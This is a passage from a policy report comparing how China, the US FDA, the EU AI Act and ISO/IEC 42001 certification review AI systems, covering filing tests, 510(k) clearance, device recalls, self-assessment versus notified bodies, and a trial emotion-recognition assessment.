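The filing requirement mainly keeps out content that the state forbids. The "core values" and discrimination groups get the most test questions and the only required refusal tests. Axios reports, for example, that Chinese chatbots can't discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or about a model that evades its operators' control. A tester might cover some of these under national security or danger to health, but the standard doesn't require it. It does tell companies to look for security flaws in their code and hidden backdoors in their models, and an assessor checks this by reading plans and records. A filing number is therefore fair evidence that a model avoided most forbidden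 political content when officials tested it, but weak evidence about other dangers.

Independent tests don't yet show how well a filing predicts a model's behaviour. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and ten other Chinese models on a benchmark whose five areas closely match the standard's five groups of risks. Such a benchmark can show whether a model also behaves well on questions its company didn't write, but it misses most of the problems that the standard misses. The benchmark also predates the current standard by about nine months. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) also tests jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The standard sets no pass rate for these.

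To measure the effect of the filing itself, researchers would need to test the same models before and after review, or compare accepted models with rejected ones. The CAC could make this possible by releasing its test scores and the versions that companies had to change.

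## United States: clearing AI medical devices on a submitted file

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review most AI tools for diagnosis or treatment before a company can sell them. For nearly all of them, this means a document review. FDA reviewers see far more information than New York's officials do, but unlike their Chinese counterparts, they don't normally put questions to the system themselves. They can hold up a product until its maker supplies better evidence.

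### Three routes to market

The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three main routes to market. The route depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale.

A 510(k), named after a section of the law, is a submission for a low-to-moderate-risk device that resembles one already on the market, known as the predicate. The maker must show that the two are "substantially equivalent". According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, the new device needs the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or differences that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA doesn't always require clinical data, and it doesn't ordinarily inspect the manufacturer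 before clearing a 510(k).

A De Novo request is for a low-to-moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The maker must show that the FDA's general rules for devices, plus special rules for the new type if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Once the FDA grants the request, other companies can use the device as a predicate for their own 510(k)s.

Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, such as those that keep a patient alive. The maker must prove that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* lists what the application must contain, including laboratory studies, clinical study protocols, complications, patient complaints and data on each subject. The FDA also inspects the company's management, design controls, production and procedures for correcting faults, so premarket approval combines a document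 review with a process audit.

Very few AI devices have taken this last route. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study by Windecker and colleagues of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. The study found that 877 had entered through a 510(k) and 22 through De Novo, which leaves four.

By 4 September 2026, the FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. The FDA authorised 335 of the listed devices in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

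### One product's file

In December 2025 the Californian company Subtle Medical submitted a 510(k) for SubtleHD-CT, a program that processes radiology images. The FDA cleared it on 15 May 2026, after 147 days, according to 510k Database's *K254120 SubtleHD-CT (1.x)* (2026). The median for AI devices cleared in 2025 was 142 days. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for a company to answer questions.

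The average 510(k) file, across all device types, is more than 1,000 pages long, over twice as long as in 2009. It describes the device and its intended use, compares the device with the predicate, and includes the labelling and test results. An AI tool needs to be tested on images that represent its intended patients and against a reference standard, which is the method for deciding the right answer for each image. For a tool that detects cancer, this might be a biopsy or the agreement of several radiologists.

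The reviewer can object to any of this and put the file on hold. If a company tested its cancer detector on 500 scans from a single hospital, for example, the reviewer could ask for scans from other hospitals and other makes of scanner, or for separate results by age group.

The FDA has disclosed that it put on hold every 510(k) it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection software, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. In each case, the reasons included problems with the company's performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had authorization for similar software.

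This is good evidence that the review is more than a formality. It doesn't show how many faulty tools the FDA stopped, because a company may have had a sound tool but described the tests badly. The figure also doesn't cover faults that reviewers missed, and the FDA gave it while defending its own review.

The main weakness, as with China's filings, is that the applicant runs the tests and reports the results. If the applicant tested its software on five sets of images and submitted only the best result, the reviewer might have no way of knowing.

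The FDA's public database lists only successful 510(k)s, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate, as with China's filings. Subtle Medical's record of 11 clearances from 11 recorded submissions since 2018 is therefore weak evidence of how strict the FDA is.

### Approving changes in advance

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k). This is awkward for AI, since a company may want to retrain its model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission for future changes when it first applies. The plan describes the changes, how the company will make and test them, and how it will assess their effects. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and IntuitionLabs dates the current version to August 2025. By one count, the FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025. Thirty of them had an approved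 plan, but SubtleHD-CT did not.

For example, the maker of a cancer detector might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the cancers in 1,000 new scans, and to do no worse than the old version in any age group. If a new version met both conditions, the maker could release it without another 510(k).

The FDA would then have reviewed the procedure for testing the new version, but not the results. A similar plan could have required a fairness test before the hiring tool's March release, though the company would still have judged the result itself. Reusing the same material also weakens the test, as it does with China's question banks.

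### What the public summaries leave out

A hospital choosing an AI tool can read the FDA's public summary but not the 1,000-page file the company submitted, most of which the summary leaves out.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and no such study for 218. The information was missing for the other 180.

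Evidence that the tools help patients is much rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals and could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. These numbers are far below 505, probably because a performance study can measure accuracy using old scans. But an accurate tool may not help patients, for instance if the extra tumours it finds would never have harmed anyone.

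The summary may omit a study that is in the file. These counts therefore show how little a buyer can check, and may understate the evidence the FDA had.

### Recalls of AI devices

If the FDA's review misses a serious fault, the maker may later have to recall the device. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum, Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault could produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

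Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This share is somewhat inflated, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. But the first year is still the riskiest in an analysis that allows for this. Companies recalled about 3.4% of devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that.

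Lee and colleagues then used the public summaries to group the devices by whether they had no reported clinical validation, had been tested on existing data, or had been tested in a prospective trial. Recalled devices averaged 3.4 recall events each if they had no reported validation, 1.9 if they had been tested on existing data and 2.0 if they had been tested in a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

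Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw figures, but an even larger difference between devices with and without hardware:

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

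After adjustment for hardware and other factors, devices with missing information had only 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Devices with hardware had 4.45 times the recall risk of software alone (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66).

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which could explain part of their result. Large public companies such as GE HealthCare build AI into scanners, and may recall a scanner because of a faulty part unrelated to the AI. Ren and colleagues, however, also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after clearance. If poor validation leads to such problems, and these lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide some of the harm from poor validation. Missing validation is therefore a reasonable warning sign for a buyer, but neither study shows that more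 testing would have prevented the recalls.

### Why recalls are a poor measure of error

A recall happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to the device and gets the maker to act. Suppose a company reports that its mammography tool misses 5% of cancers, but in ordinary use it misses 10%. If hospitals use it to screen 20,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, it will miss about ten cancers instead of five. The extra five may be scattered across several hospitals, and doctors may not discover them for a year or more. Because doctors would expect the tool to miss some cancers, they might never suspect a fault.

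Recall counts can also mislead in the other direction. A company may recall a device over its labelling or because of a change it made after clearance, which the original reviewer couldn't have caught. People are also more likely to find a fault in a widely used device. And Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that fixed a problem without an official recall. So the 6.3% doesn't measure the share of devices that are faulty or the share of faults that the FDA missed.

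Comparing recall rates between routes would be even less informative. The FDA sends riskier devices to premarket approval, so those devices might be recalled more often even if their review was much better. Companies had recalled two of the six implanted devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, but six devices are far too few to support a conclusion. To learn what the deeper review adds, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different routes, but the FDA's system is designed to send similar devices through the same route.

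### The case for and against the light route

The FDA argues that reviewing devices more deeply than their risk requires would raise costs, delay treatment and take staff away from riskier products. Fees are also much lower for a 510(k) than for premarket approval. The FDA adds that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are recalled in its two most serious recall classes. This figure is only modest support, because many faults may never lead to a recall. The argument about delay is stronger, especially when a tool's task is simple and a doctor can easily check its output.

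Critics object that the 510(k) process can let weak evidence for one device support the clearance of the next. Lunde points out that many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation. Small differences could also add up. If the first tool finds 90% of cancers and the FDA accepts successors that each find two percentage points fewer than the one before, the fifth successor will find only 80%. A reviewer can prevent this by asking for a fixed minimum performance. The FDA can also bar an old device from being used as a predicate, and by its own count it has done this to 1,758 devices since 1976, most of them since 2012.

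Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. The second idea looks like the better compromise for lower-risk tools. Patients would get them just as quickly, and companies would have a strong reason to finish their studies. It would work only if the FDA were willing to withdraw products that hospitals had come to rely on.

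### What changed in 2026

The FDA rejected a petition, supported by the radiology software maker Harrison.ai, to exempt four types of radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. Companies would have assessed the risks themselves and chosen how to monitor their products after launch. The petition drew at least 45 public comments, most of them opposed.

In its refusal of 1 April, the FDA said that an earlier clearance doesn't prove that a company can develop the next product well. It also disputed the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice when such software changes for the worse. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software's warning is right. The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans instead. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of updates from its device centre, lists another official notice about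 exempting these devices on 16 September, so the April refusal may not be final.

Other changes have made review lighter for some products. In January the FDA loosened its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, so fewer of these programs need review before sale. In June it issued an order on radiology software that takes measurements from images and has a change control plan. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*, makers of similar products can use the existing device as a predicate and file a 510(k) instead of a De Novo request.

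The biggest open question is how to review generative AI, which can give a different answer each time and handle a wide range of requests. In August the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks outside the clinic, then in a clinical stage to confirm that it works as intended. This would make clinical evidence a more regular part of the review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported matching the evidence to how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It also warned that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access.

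Some generative AI devices may reach patients before a full review. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), an article on a health-technology site, describes an FDA pilot that lets companies supply these devices before proving they are safe. The value of that approach would depend on how closely the FDA monitored the devices in use, because doctors are least likely to report the faults that are hardest for them to notice. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

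## European Union: self-assessment or an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act will require a conformity assessment for every AI system it classes as high-risk, but in most cases the company that makes the system will do the assessment itself. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, that assessor can demand more than an FDA reviewer normally sees in a 510(k). Neither kind of assessment is compulsory yet, because the EU postponed these rules in July 2026.

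The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and biometrics. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Both groups must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, also needs a quality management system.

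A provider can exempt its Annex III system by concluding that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The company judges this for itself, as in New York, but it must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. A New York employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool doesn't have to document or register that decision.

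### How a provider assesses itself

The self-assessment procedure, which the Act calls internal control, is very short. *Annex VI*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, asks the provider to make three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
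3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then issues an EU declaration of conformity.

The maker of the hiring tool described earlier would use this procedure. In the first check, it would ask whether it has a rule that every new model must pass a fairness test before release. In the second, it would read its own file, including the good results from January. In the third, it would compare the file with what its engineers did. A careful company would notice that the file describes January's model, while customers are using March's.

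Internal control is more than a document review, because the third check amounts to a small process audit. But it requires no new test of the system. If the company's test plan never covered employment gaps, the company could pass all three checks with a tool that marks down people who had spent a year out of work. No outsider has to read the file before the tool goes on sale.

### How a notified body assesses a provider

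A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law. *Annex VII*, on the European Commission's website, sets out its procedure, which has one part for the company and one for the system.

The provider first applies to a notified body of its choice for an assessment of its quality management system. It lists the AI systems that the quality management system covers, and submits its written procedures and the technical documentation for each AI system. It also declares that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, so it can't apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and gives its reasons.

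The provider makes a second application for the particular AI system. The notified body reads the technical documentation, and can go further in three ways:

- **Data.** Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- **Tests.** It can require more evidence or more tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
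- **The model.** It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, and only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

Suppose a company reports that its face recognition system wrongly matches one face in 10,000, whatever the person's ethnicity. The notified body could look at whose faces were in the test data and ask for results on a second set of images. If the results looked doubtful, it could run its own test. It could ask for the model itself only if it still couldn't tell whether the system met the requirements.

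Access to the training data is an advantage over China's filing process, where officials don't see it. The restriction on model access protects trade secrets but could make unexpected faults harder to find. An assessor with no particular suspicion would gain most from white-box access, but will struggle to explain why every other method has failed.

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system. It can visit the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its AI, and it can retest certified systems. Annex VII doesn't specify how often these audits take place or require any to be unannounced.

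An Annex VII assessment therefore always includes a document review and a process audit, but includes a system audit only if the notified body wants one. An assessor who finds the provider's test results convincing can issue a certificate without running the system. In that respect the procedure is less demanding than Guangdong's, where the provincial office does its own testing of the model.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

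*Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, sets out who assesses what. The table combines it with the changes made in July 2026.

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
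| Biometric system whose provider has not | A notified body |
| Biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, if it goes through Annex VII | A public market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law for that product requires |

Biometric systems here means remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

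Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The Act's own requirements are general, and a standard can turn them into specific measurements and procedures. If a provider follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Where standards are lacking, the Commission can issue common specifications, which play a similar role.

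A provider of a biometric system cannot assess itself if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications, or if it applied a standard only in part. If the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. As more standards appear, fewer biometric systems will need an outside assessor. This is partly reasonable, because a company can check itself more reliably against a specific test than against a general legal duty, but it still has the same interest in passing.

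For hiring tools and the other Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system whether or not standards exist. Without standards, it has to work out alone what the law means by, say, an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act therefore treats unclear criteria as a reason to bring in an outside assessor for face recognition, but not for hiring.

The standards are late. A standard for quality management systems came out in October 2026, but a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. Even then, this one would not be enough to let a biometric provider assess itself, because Article 43 makes self-assessment depend on standards for the technical requirements, such as data and accuracy, and the quality management system is a separate duty.

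AI in regulated products is checked as part of the product's own assessment. For example, a notified body that examines a medical device under medical device law also checks the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

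The July 2026 changes formally require a deeper assessment of these products. The old text applied Annex VII's rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model. The new text adds the annex's examination of the quality management system and its periodic audits. Lawmakers described this addition as a technical correction. The changes also removed machinery from this procedure. AI in machines will instead have to meet requirements that the Commission is to add to machinery law by August 2028.

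Another change affects who picks the assessor. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body. The provider still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses the assessor, so a notified body has less reason to be lenient in the hope of winning the next contract. The rule for systems built on a company's own model exempts AI in regulated products, so it will mostly matter for biometrics.

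### When a change needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale, that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, notes that changes the provider determined in advance and documented are exempt. Article 43 applies this exemption to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale.

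The exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but under internal control the provider both writes the plan and accepts it. The maker of the hiring tool could write in its file that it will replace the scoring model every March and test the new one in-house. The authorities would decide whether that counts as a properly documented change, but they may never look at the file.

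The two procedures also differ in who decides whether a change matters. Under internal control, the maker of the hiring tool would decide whether March's new model affected compliance. If it didn't run the fairness test, it might sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

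### What the EU postponed in July 2026

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most of its rules would apply, with another year for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July, moved the rules for high-risk systems to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months
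- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year

The regulation gives two main reasons: the standards were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. As a result, no provider has yet had to complete either procedure, and nobody can say how many faulty systems the procedures will catch.

Many older systems will go unassessed for longer. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit is sold, the whole model counts as being on the market. A company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to new customers for years without assessing it. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long,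 so much will depend on how strictly authorities interpret "significant". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The regulation also tries to increase the supply of assessors. Organisations that already assess products such as medical devices can apply once, through a single procedure, for designation under both the product law and the AI Act. In the meantime, they can assess AI in those products if their existing designation covered certain requirements that the Act sets for notified bodies. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

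The regulation doesn't give the number of notified bodies that member states have designated under the Act. A total would be a poor guide to capacity because each designation covers only particular kinds of AI, identified by codes. For example, the maker of an emotion recognition system that uses video would need a notified body with the code for emotion recognition, and probably the one for image and video processing as well.

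Smaller companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The form saves companies work but gives an assessor less to read. A notified body can make up for this by asking for more evidence, but under internal control there may be no outside assessor to ask for it.

### A trial self-assessment of emotion recognition

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a trial self-assessment of a real system by researchers in Graz. They assessed software from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a visitor's face and the film changes according to the emotion detected. The original software was no longer under development, so they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

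The team took its criteria from the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team examined only reliability and fairness because it lacked time for other areas that also carried a medium risk.

The rebuilt model chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the model looked mediocre but not useless. On closer testing, the team found that its confidence in its answers averaged only about 27%. They also measured how evenly it spread its confidence, using entropy, which is −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gives emotion *i*. The maximum for four emotions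 is ln 4, or about 1.39, when each has a probability of 25%. The model scored 1.38, so it was rating all four emotions as almost equally likely.

The existing documentation reported accuracy but not confidence, so someone who only read it would have missed this fault. The other big fault, which was easier to see in the documentation, was that the data had no labels for age, sex or race, so it was impossible to check for fairness.

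The team then built a larger model, added a third set of images and used software to label the faces by age, sex and race. The results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | not measurable | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | not measurable | about 70%, 67% and 62% |
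| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | not measurable | 45.6% |

The new model is probably better, but the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the gain may not be exactly 14 points. The fairness figures also depend on how accurately the labelling software estimated people's age, sex and race.

The rise in confidence is more doubtful evidence of reliability. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. The old model's confidence was far too low, at 27% compared with 54% accuracy. The new model's confidence appears too high, at about ten points above its accuracy. Part of the rise may come from a new training method that, unlike the old one, treats the model's scores as probabilities. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as a success, but an outside assessor might have asked about calibration.

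They concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy was above a minimum of 60%, and they judged the gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups acceptable. They don't explain why 60% is enough or why that gap is acceptable. They also passed the model although its accuracy for people aged 70 or over was more than 22 points below its accuracy for every other age group. They had found no more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, and they say this problem would have to be fixed before the model was put to other uses.

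That decision may be reasonable for an art installation but would be a bad one for a care home, and a company selling to both would have an obvious reason to prefer the lenient answer. The team disclosed the weakness in full, but Annex VI doesn't require a provider to publish its assessment.

The team also couldn't determine whether the system complies with the Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue predates the final law and is not a harmonised standard. The Act also requires a quality management system and monitoring after sale. Since February 2025, it has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, wouldn't prove compliance either. Because emotion recognition counts as biometric, a commercial provider that relied on the catalogue alone would need a notified body once the rules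 apply.

The trial does support one argument for self-assessment. The assessors were also the developers, so they could fix each problem as they found it, and they say the catalogue guided the improvements. In an earlier attempt, they assessed software they couldn't change and could only list its faults.

### Which requirements need a test

The Act sets requirements for both how a company works and how its system behaves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's duties into 11 requirements and matches each with practical checks drawn from standards, audit manuals and research papers. It calls a check a "control" if it concerns procedures, documents or safeguards, and a "test" if it measures how the system behaves or performs.

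Two of the 11 requirements show how much the balance can vary:

| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Manual override; supervision by an operator; oversight by the organisation; informed consent; user preferences; opting in or out; tamper-evident logs | None |
| Robustness and safety | Backup components; handover to a person after a failure | Stress testing; detecting shifts in the data; deliberately causing faults; simulated attacks; calibration of confidence scores |

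An assessor who only reads documents could therefore assess much of human oversight, but would have to rely on the provider for most of the evidence on robustness. The fault in the emotion recognition model belongs in the second row because the team found it only when they measured confidence.

The division is less clear in practice. One of the controls is to confirm that a person can take over from the system at any time. A company's manual might describe an override button, but an assessor needs to watch an operator try to use it to know whether they can find and press it in time. Human oversight may be the requirement for which a paper check is most misleading, because it is easy to document but hard to achieve.

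But an assessor can do some of the tests on paper. Buscemi and colleagues suggest examining whether the company carries out simulated attacks and whether the system has undergone stress testing. A provider could satisfy both checks with a report. A "test" in a list of checks may therefore mean either direct assessment or indirect verification. The mapping is the researchers' own interpretation, which they don't present as complete, and it has no legal force.

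### The case for and against self-assessment

Supporters of self-assessment can point to the shortage of assessors. If every hiring tool, exam-grading program and credit-scoring model needed a notified body while there were too few of them, useful products would be delayed or assessors would rush. For this reason, the Act requires the Commission to consider whether notified bodies have the capacity before it uses its power to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other Annex III uses.

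The provider also knows its system best. It already has the data, the model and the engineers, so it can investigate anything without negotiating access, risking a leak or paying an outside assessor. These are good reasons for a company to check its own work thoroughly, but they don't show that it should make the final decision. A notified body can use the provider's tests and add its own.

The most important argument for self-assessment is that authorities can step in later. A provider must monitor its system after sale and report serious incidents, and market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation, investigate and impose fines. A company that expects an inspection has a reason to assess itself honestly.

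The strength of that reason depends on how often authorities inspect systems. If they picked 2% of self-assessed systems at random each year, a faulty one would have about a 90% chance of going five years without an inspection. Following up complaints and incidents could help them find more faults, but it works badly for those nobody notices, such as the hiring tool's penalty for employment gaps. The EU also gave delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the rules, so there may be a shortage of inspectors after sale as well as of assessors before it.

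Another objection to self-assessment is the conflict of interest. The emotion recognition trial shows that even candid assessors have considerable room for judgement. A company under commercial pressure could choose a low threshold, test only the groups on which its system does well and declare the remaining gaps acceptable. It could do all this without making a false statement.

An outside assessor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. For uses such as hiring, where victims can rarely detect a fault, the best first step would probably be to require only the part of Annex VII in which an independent assessor checks the file and the test results and can run new tests. This would need fewer assessors than full audits of every provider.

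Before extending Annex VII, the Commission must also consider how effective internal control has been at preventing harm. Self-assessments can't show this, because providers won't report faults they missed. Notified bodies or authorities could find out by fully reassessing a random sample of self-assessed systems and counting the faults the providers missed.

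## ISO/IEC 42001: auditing how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet it. Certification, which is voluntary, resembles the part of the EU's Annex VII procedure in which a notified body examines a provider's quality management system, but it doesn't include the part in which the body assesses a particular AI system.

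Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to the think tank CEPA.

### What the standard requires

The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the standard shares its structure with ISO 9001, which covers quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. An organisation plans its controls, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

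The maker of the hiring tool described earlier would start by adopting an AI policy and making someone responsible for it. Its staff would list what could go wrong, such as unfair scores, and assess how the tool might affect job applicants. They would then choose controls, for example a fairness test before every release, and record their choices in a document called the statement of applicability. Annex A of the standard offers controls to choose from, and *LAAF* (2026) lists the annex's subjects as policy, roles, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency and third-party relationships. After that the company would have to keep records, audit itself, report to its management and fix any problems.

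The standard doesn't specify how fair a hiring tool must be. It leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to contracts, the law and the organisation's circumstances, and *CORTEX* (2025) notes that the standard contains no technical list of the ways AI can fail. One company could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.70 for its hiring tool and another 0.90, and both could be certified. An auditor might question the lower figure, but the standard provides no minimum to compare it with.

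A certificate is therefore evidence about the company's management. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it attests to a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not that any system is safe, lawful or fair. Under the rules for certifiers, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and the company may not suggest that the certifier has certified a product.

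### The three-year cycle

Certifiers follow two standards of their own. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for audits of AI management systems. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of the rules in both.

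**Application.** The company proposes a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. The certifier decides whether it has the expertise for the job, chooses auditors and calculates how much time they need. It must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company must say in advance if it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it can audit the company adequately without that material, the audit goes ahead.

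**Stage 1** is mainly a document review, although the auditor also meets senior managers. It usually takes two days, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, which describes one certifier's procedure. The auditor reads the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the records of internal audits, and reports any problems the company should fix before the next stage.

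In Stage 2, auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and review a sample of records. LRQA also tests a sample of the controls that affect the quality of the company's AI products.

A person who didn't take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. If the auditors found a major nonconformity, such as a required procedure that the company never put into practice, the company has to correct it before it can be certified. For a minor one, it only needs a correction plan that the certifier accepts. A newly certified company may therefore still have known weaknesses.

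Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year until recertification, and LRQA normally visits every six months. The auditors look at complaints, changes, internal audits and earlier nonconformities. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says that a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit and that auditors often check only a sample of the controls.

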